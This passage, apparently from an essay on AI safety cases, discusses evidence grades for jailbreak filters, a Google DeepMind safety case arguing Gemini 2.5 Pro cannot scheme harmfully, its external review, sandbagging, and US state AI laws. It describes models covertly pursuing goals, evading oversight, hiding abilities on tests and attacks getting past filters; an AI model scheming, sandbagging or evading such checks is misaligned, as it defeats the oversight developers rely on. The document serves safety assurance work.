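| Control | Is in jail | Couldn't cause one given the restrictions on it |
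| Trustworthiness | Doesn't steal | Could cause one but reliably won't |
| Deference | Can't get at it, says the head of the security firm | Is safe, according to a credible AI adviser |

Filters and CaMeL support control arguments, and refusal training supports trustworthiness arguments. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move down the table as models become more capable, because a model that can do half of the economy's mental work will probably have some dangerous abilities too. Trustworthiness arguments are harder to make than inability arguments because testers may never sample the rare inputs that cause a disaster, and users may try harder to find jailbreaks than the testers did.

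### Where a mechanism enters

A mechanism can be evidence in its own right. Lee, Zhu and colleagues list mechanistic evidence as one of seven families of evidence, separate from empirical results, formal methods and data from use. They also include causal or explanatory arguments among their types of argument. Their scheme is descriptive, however, and doesn't specify when a developer needs a given family of evidence. They write that the internal mechanisms of large neural networks can't be interpreted in causal terms, so safety arguments that depend on understanding each component don't fully apply.

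A mechanism can also connect test results to deployment. Bloomfield and Rushby give an example from ordinary software, in which engineers use a program to judge whether a system has passed its tests. The engineers have checked this program thoroughly, but only on the previous version of the system, and the requirements have since changed a little. Their check doesn't show that the program works for the changed requirements unless they know more about how it is built. Similarly, a developer who tested a filter on last year's model needs to know more about how the filter is built before treating those results as evidence about this year's model.

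Finally, explaining a mechanism can address a defeater, a reason to doubt a claim. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish undercutting defeat, where the evidence is too weak to support the claim, from rebutting defeat, where evidence contradicts it. If testers used only weak attacks, that undercuts the claim that a filter is robust. A good explanation of why stronger attacks should also fail, supported by tests, would reduce the doubt. A working jailbreak rebuts the claim, and the developer then has to repair the filter or claim less, however good the explanation.

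### Weighing evidence and doubt

Assurance 2.0 is Bloomfield and Rushby's method for building and checking safety cases. One of its rules is that evidence should distinguish a claim from its opposite. If c is the claim, ¬c its denial and e the evidence, one measure they discuss is

(P(e | c) − P(e | ¬c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | ¬c))

The result is near 1 for strong evidence, near 0 for evidence that is about as likely whether the claim is true or false, and negative for evidence against the claim. Suppose every robust defence passes a static test, but so do 80% of weak ones. A pass then scores (1 − 0.8)/(1 + 0.8) ≈ 0.11. If every robust defence also passes an adaptive test, but only 5% of weak ones do, a pass on that test scores about 0.90. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise against putting numbers into the formula and recommend rough judgements such as low, medium and high. Even to make these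 judgements, a developer has to ask how often a weak defence would have produced the same result.

Another rule is to search for defeaters until no remaining credible doubt would change the conclusion. Some doubts always remain, but people must have examined and consciously accepted them. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) explain in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* that the people who judge a case are prone to confirmation bias.

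When a safety case depends on several claims all being true, we need more confidence in each claim than in the case as a whole. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied Assurance 2.0 to a fragment of a safety case for the claim that a model can't help with cyberattacks. All seven components of the fragment had to hold. If they are independent and equally likely to be true, 95% confidence in the fragment requires about 99.3% confidence in each component (0.95^(1/7)). With 95% confidence in each, confidence in the fragment is only 70%. Barrett, Fox and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify 99.3% for judgements about the future, and a full case has many more components.

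They suggest that separate arguments for the same claim could help. If two independent arguments each leave a 10% doubt, the chance that both fail is 1%. But two collections of well-known jailbreaks are far from independent. An adaptive test and a tested mechanism are closer to independent. Weak attackers can spoil the test, and researchers can overlook a pathway when they study the mechanism, but neither mistake makes the other much more likely.

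### Google DeepMind's scheming case

In 2025 Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case for using Gemini 2.5 Pro inside the company. It concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer didn't intend. The main claim is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". The argument has two parts. First, to cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both basic situational awareness, meaning a grasp of what it is and where it is running, and the stealth of the most skilled humans. Second, tests show that Gemini lacks at least one of these.

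*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports a review by six outside reviewers that took about four person-months. The reviewers praise DeepMind for publishing an unusually explicit argument that lists some of the objections that could defeat it. They couldn't tell whether the company had used the argument to decide on deployment or meant it as research, and they judged it by the standard for a deployment decision. To counter the bias of the system's designers, they tried to show that the system was unsafe.

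Many of the gaps they found were basic. DeepMind hadn't defined "severe harm", or said whether "internal deployment" meant its own staff or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It was unclear whether the claim covered only the model or also its tools, memory and monitors. DeepMind also hadn't concretely described the human oversight that a scheming model would have to evade.

To support its claim that severe harm takes great stealth, DeepMind had compared models to employees, arguing that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company. The reviewers countered with two accidents that required no stealth. In the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, one faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after bad code sent over four million orders in 45 minutes. The CrowdStrike example is better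 because Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. A model could presumably submit an equally harmful change on purpose.

The tests were also narrower than they looked. Nine of the eleven situational awareness tests depended on the model noticing that a task was impossible without changing a configuration file. The reviewers thought only two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim. They judged the results moderate evidence that Gemini lacked the abilities the tests measured, but weak evidence that it lacked the abilities that matter in deployment.

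### What an explanation would have added

A model might also fail a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A model that lacks situational awareness will fail DeepMind's tests, and so will one that has it and hides it. If both are certain to fail, Bloomfield and Rushby's measure gives a failed test zero weight in deciding between them, and more tests of the same kind would add no weight.

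Researchers have to intervene on the model to tell the two apart. Clymer and colleagues' standard inability argument includes fine-tuning the model to do the dangerous tasks, because a model that still fails after training on good examples probably lacks the ability. Researchers could also suppress the features involved in recognising tests, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and see whether the scores rise. The reviewers note that DeepMind used neither interpretability nor methods designed to bring out hidden abilities. These would have provided some evidence against the most worrying alternative, that the model was hiding its abilities, though they wouldn't have ruled it out, since a sufficiently capable model might resist fine-tuning and current tools can't prove that something is absent.

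An explanation could also have linked the tests to real sabotage. If researchers knew that editing a configuration file and sabotaging a research project depended on the same internal ability, failure at one would be evidence about the other. Without that knowledge, they can only guess at the link from how similar the tasks look.

Most of the other gaps had nothing to do with the model's internals. Interpretability would not define severe harm, describe the oversight or show which employees could use the system. A developer should write these things down before spending a year tracing features.

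Feakins and colleagues make a broader version of this complaint. They argue that aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, and that tests such as firing birds into the engine are only part of the safety case. AI safety cases tend to begin when the model is finished and to rely on observed robustness, treating the model as safe because the developer couldn't find anything wrong.

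Their remedy is to gather evidence about risks from the start of development until the system is retired. This would help most where people know what a design decision does. Engineers can usually predict how a thicker part will behave, but developers often can't predict how a change to training will affect a model. Leaving dangerous biology out of the training data is one of the few choices with a well-tested explanation. For many others, careful records would show that the developer was diligent, but not that the decisions worked.

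### One claim at five grades

Each grade of support justifies a different version of the claim "this filter stops universal jailbreaks" and leaves different defeaters unanswered. The figures in the table are invented.

| Grade | What the developer can claim | Defeaters that remain |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Static tests | The filter stopped 99% of a fixed set of known universal jailbreaks. | New jailbreaks may work. The set may resemble the filter's training data. |
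| 2. Adaptive tests | Attackers who targeted this filter for 2,000 hours found no universal jailbreak. | People with more skill, time or automation may find one. The result may not hold for the next model. |
| 3. Causal account | The filter works by detecting a signal inside the model that accompanies harmful answers. When researchers suppressed the signal, jailbreaks got through. | The model may be able to write harmful answers without the signal. An attack may weaken the signal. |
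| 4. Successful predictions | The account correctly predicted which new kinds of attack would fail and which would succeed, including on an updated model. | Kinds of attack that nobody has thought of may work. |
| 5. Guarantee | No attack of a defined class can get a defined kind of answer past the filter, if the listed assumptions hold. | An assumption may be false. Some attacks or harmful answers may fall outside the definitions. |

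Only the first two versions of the claim are realistic for today's filters. Anthropic's best filters had grade 2 support, and the defeater about automation proved true when the UK's AI Security Institute built an automated attack that got past them. A safety case that listed this defeater as open would have been more useful than one that reported only the hours of testing, because decision-makers would have known what to investigate next.

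Better knowledge of a filter can also force its developer to claim less. If an account of the filter predicts that a certain kind of universal jailbreak will succeed, and a test confirms it, the original claim is false. The developer then has to repair the filter or exclude such attacks from the claim. The account correctly identified a weakness, but in a summary that gives only the number of successful attacks, the filter would look worse than one that nobody had studied.

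Grade 5 requires a definition of "harmful answer" that software can apply. Nobody has such a definition for help with weapons, so a guarantee would have to be much narrower than the original claim.

Some defeaters remain at every grade unless the safety case covers more than the classifier, because an explanation of how the classifier recognises harm does not address them. In Anthropic's first public test, a software bug let text through after the filter had triggered. An attacker could also spread attempts over many accounts, or an engineer could later change the threshold.

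### A rule that scales with the stakes

Other industries ask for stronger evidence when more is at stake. Clymer and colleagues reproduce a chart from aviation that combines five levels of severity with five levels of probability, and recommend lower acceptable probabilities for graver harms from AI. Barrett, Fox and colleagues point out that standards for cars and aircraft software specify how much rigour each level of risk requires, but that no such standard exists for frontier AI.

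As the possible harm from a failure grows, a safety case may need a different kind of evidence as well as more of it. Suppose a company tolerates an average loss of one dollar per task. If a failure costs $100, it can accept one failure in 100 tasks, and by the rule of three about 300 clean trials are enough to support that. If a failure costs $1 billion, it needs about three billion clean trials, all independent and typical of real use. The DeepMind reviewers say that systems that could cause severe harm typically need failure probabilities of around one in a billion, and that they know of no way to demonstrate this by testing alone. The rest of the confidence has to come from knowing how the system works, or from limits on what it can do.

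A simple rule would therefore require more explanation when the possible harm is larger, harder to reverse, or would occur in conditions less like those of the tests. The table applies this rule to five decisions. The required grades are a judgement about how much explanation each decision might need.

| Decision | Harm and conditions | Required | Available now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let a coding agent edit files that have backups | Small, reversible, close to the tests | Grade 1, and counting failures after release | Yes |
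| Let an agent read strangers' emails and make payments | Moderate, partly reversible, attackers adapt | Grade 3 | Yes, if software outside the model controls payments |
| Rely on a filter to prevent help with weapons | Catastrophic, irreversible, attackers adapt | Grade 4 | No, grade 2 at best |
| Publish the weights of a model trained without dangerous biology | Catastrophic, nobody can recall the weights, attackers can retrain the model | Grade 4 | Partly, in small models |
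| Give a possibly scheming model wide access inside a company | Catastrophic, the model may act differently in tests | Grade 4 | No |

The rule works sensibly for the two less dangerous decisions. It doesn't delay ordinary coding work, and for a payment agent it favours defences like CaMeL over a classifier with a good score. The published-weights case is a close call, but the known explanation also predicts, and tests confirmed, that attackers can get round the protection by retraining the model and supplying the missing text.

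For the other two decisions, nobody can meet the requirement. The developer can then decide not to go ahead, or change the plan so that less depends on the unexplained defence, for example by giving the model fewer tools or limiting who can use it. Anthropic, for instance, paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse filters.

The rule is also partly circular, because judging how far a deployment is from the tests requires knowing which differences matter, and that takes some knowledge of how the defence works. A practical solution is to treat any new model, tool, group of users or type of attacker as a move away from tested conditions until there is evidence that it makes no difference. This will sometimes create unnecessary work, which the developer can reduce by learning what the defence depends on.

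Developers should be free to add a filter without explaining how it works, since an extra layer may help and usually does little harm. But they must explain it if they cite it as the reason a dangerous model is safe to release.

### What the decision-maker should understand

An explanation in a document is of little use if the person making the decision doesn't understand it. Barrett and Bloomfield, who worked on the DeepMind review, took up this problem with other colleagues in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (August 2026). They argue that a safety case used to be good evidence that its writers understood the system, but that this is less true now that companies work under time pressure and AI can produce documents that look coherent without anyone having thought them through.

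They propose that decision-makers write a statement of their own understanding of the system and its surroundings, the safety argument, the decision, and why this is the right decision to be considering. Decision-makers should be able to reason about each of these, explain it, predict what would happen if something changed, challenge it and revise it. If they rely on an expert for some part, they have to say so and justify their trust.

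The statement includes a list of what the person doesn't understand. Each entry records how well they understand the item and whether their decision depends on understanding it. A manager may not know how an evaluation works internally, which is acceptable if only its result matters. But if the decision depends on an assumption the manager only half understands, someone has to resolve the gap, the manager needs good grounds to trust an expert, or the decision should wait. This is a reasonable way to decide which mechanisms a safety case needs to explain. It has to cover only the parts of the model on which the decision depends.

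Decision-makers should also identify which simplifications are "true enough", an idea the paper takes from the philosopher Catherine Elgin. For example, the statement that a single direction controls refusal is true enough to predict what removing that direction will do in many open models, but not to support a claim that monitoring the direction will catch every failure.

Barrett and colleagues tried the method on an imaginary robot company that wants to use a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5. The DeepMind case was of limited use because it concerned Google's internal use and harms that the reviewers had put above $1 billion, whereas the robot company wanted to keep losses below $10 million. The team couldn't justify deploying the agent as first planned, so it added safeguards to the design and narrowed the decision to whether to invest in better controls and gather more evidence.

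This result is encouraging but limited. The team members played the roles themselves, and nobody took the tests they designed to measure a decision-maker's understanding. It is also unclear how far deference can go. A chief executive might rely on a technical director, who relies on a head of research, who relies on the safety engineers, but someone in that chain has to know why the defence works.

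### Cost, persuasion and impossible demands

The obvious objection is that explanations take too much work. One round of the DeepMind review took four person-months, with little input from the company, and a frontier model may be obsolete within months. Explaining a defence inside a model could take far more work than reviewing a document. However, the reviewers noticed many of the problems on their first reading, so a quick early check could catch much of what is wrong. A rule that requires more explanation when the stakes are higher also spares most products the full effort. The work is hardest to justify if the explanation holds for only one model, which is a good reason to prefer defences outside the model where they exist.

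Another worry is that companies will produce whatever explanation they need. *Should the AI Safety Community Prioritize Safety Cases* warns that asking people to argue for safety may encourage motivated reasoning. It also quotes Clymer, who expects safety cases to be valuable mostly because they make researchers think more clearly. Ryan Greenblatt has argued that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence rather than on making safety cases. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks, and that Greenblatt's criticism applies to what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document that merely approves a decision already made.

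Both sides have a point, because the same template can produce either kind of document. Barrett and colleagues describe a symptom they call "pathological coherence", where a case is consistent because its writers left out the awkward facts. Clymer and colleagues suggest that independent experts write an opposing "risk case", so that regulators in effect put the system on trial. Feakins and colleagues object that safety authorities such as the UK's Ministry of Defence have considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventor of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases rather than accompany them. Still, the DeepMind reviewers wrote three such opposing arguments, which produced specific objections that the company could answer.

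The best protection against explanations invented to suit a safety case is to count only those that could have failed a test. If a developer has to state in advance which attacks will succeed, and outsiders then run those attacks, a persuasive story won't be enough. Outsiders should choose at least some of the attacks, because otherwise the developer could pick only those whose results are easy to predict.

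The hardest objection is that regulators might demand something nobody can supply. If Lee, Zhu and colleagues are right about large networks, a strict requirement for mechanisms would effectively ban some uses of frontier models. Some people would welcome that, while others would point out that companies tend to meet impossible requirements only on paper. But a safety case needn't explain the whole network. Developers can already explain restrictions on an agent's tools, and they can test causal accounts of particular defences in open models. For the rest, a safety case could state that a defence is unexplained, name the person who accepted the risk, and set a deadline for the developer to review the decision. This is much weaker than an explanation, but it prevents people from mistaking a good test score for an explanation.

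### What three state laws require

Three US states have passed laws on frontier AI safety, and none of the main duties they impose is to explain why a safeguard works.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) lists four main duties for covered developers. They must publish a safety framework, report on a new frontier model before making it available, send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, the framework has to explain how the company identifies, assesses and mitigates catastrophic risks. A developer could do this by describing a filter and giving its test results, without explaining why the filter works. This fits the law, which a California Assembly analysis describes as a "very light-touch approach"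 that relies on transparency.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027. The RAISE Act will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

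These laws could still encourage explanations indirectly. According to the bill's digest on CalMatters, SB 53 requires large developers to implement the frameworks they publish. A company that promised a tested explanation for its most important safeguards would presumably have to provide one. Few companies will make that promise, since a vaguer framework is easier to follow. Auditors in Illinois may ask why a safeguard works, but a developer could give them more test results instead of an explanation.

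A suitable, modest amendment to transparency-based laws would require developers to state what kind of evidence supports each safeguard on which a catastrophic-risk assessment depends, and which defeaters remain open. Details that could help attackers could go to the regulator in confidence. If a company didn't understand how a safeguard works, it would have to say so, but it wouldn't have to provide an explanation.
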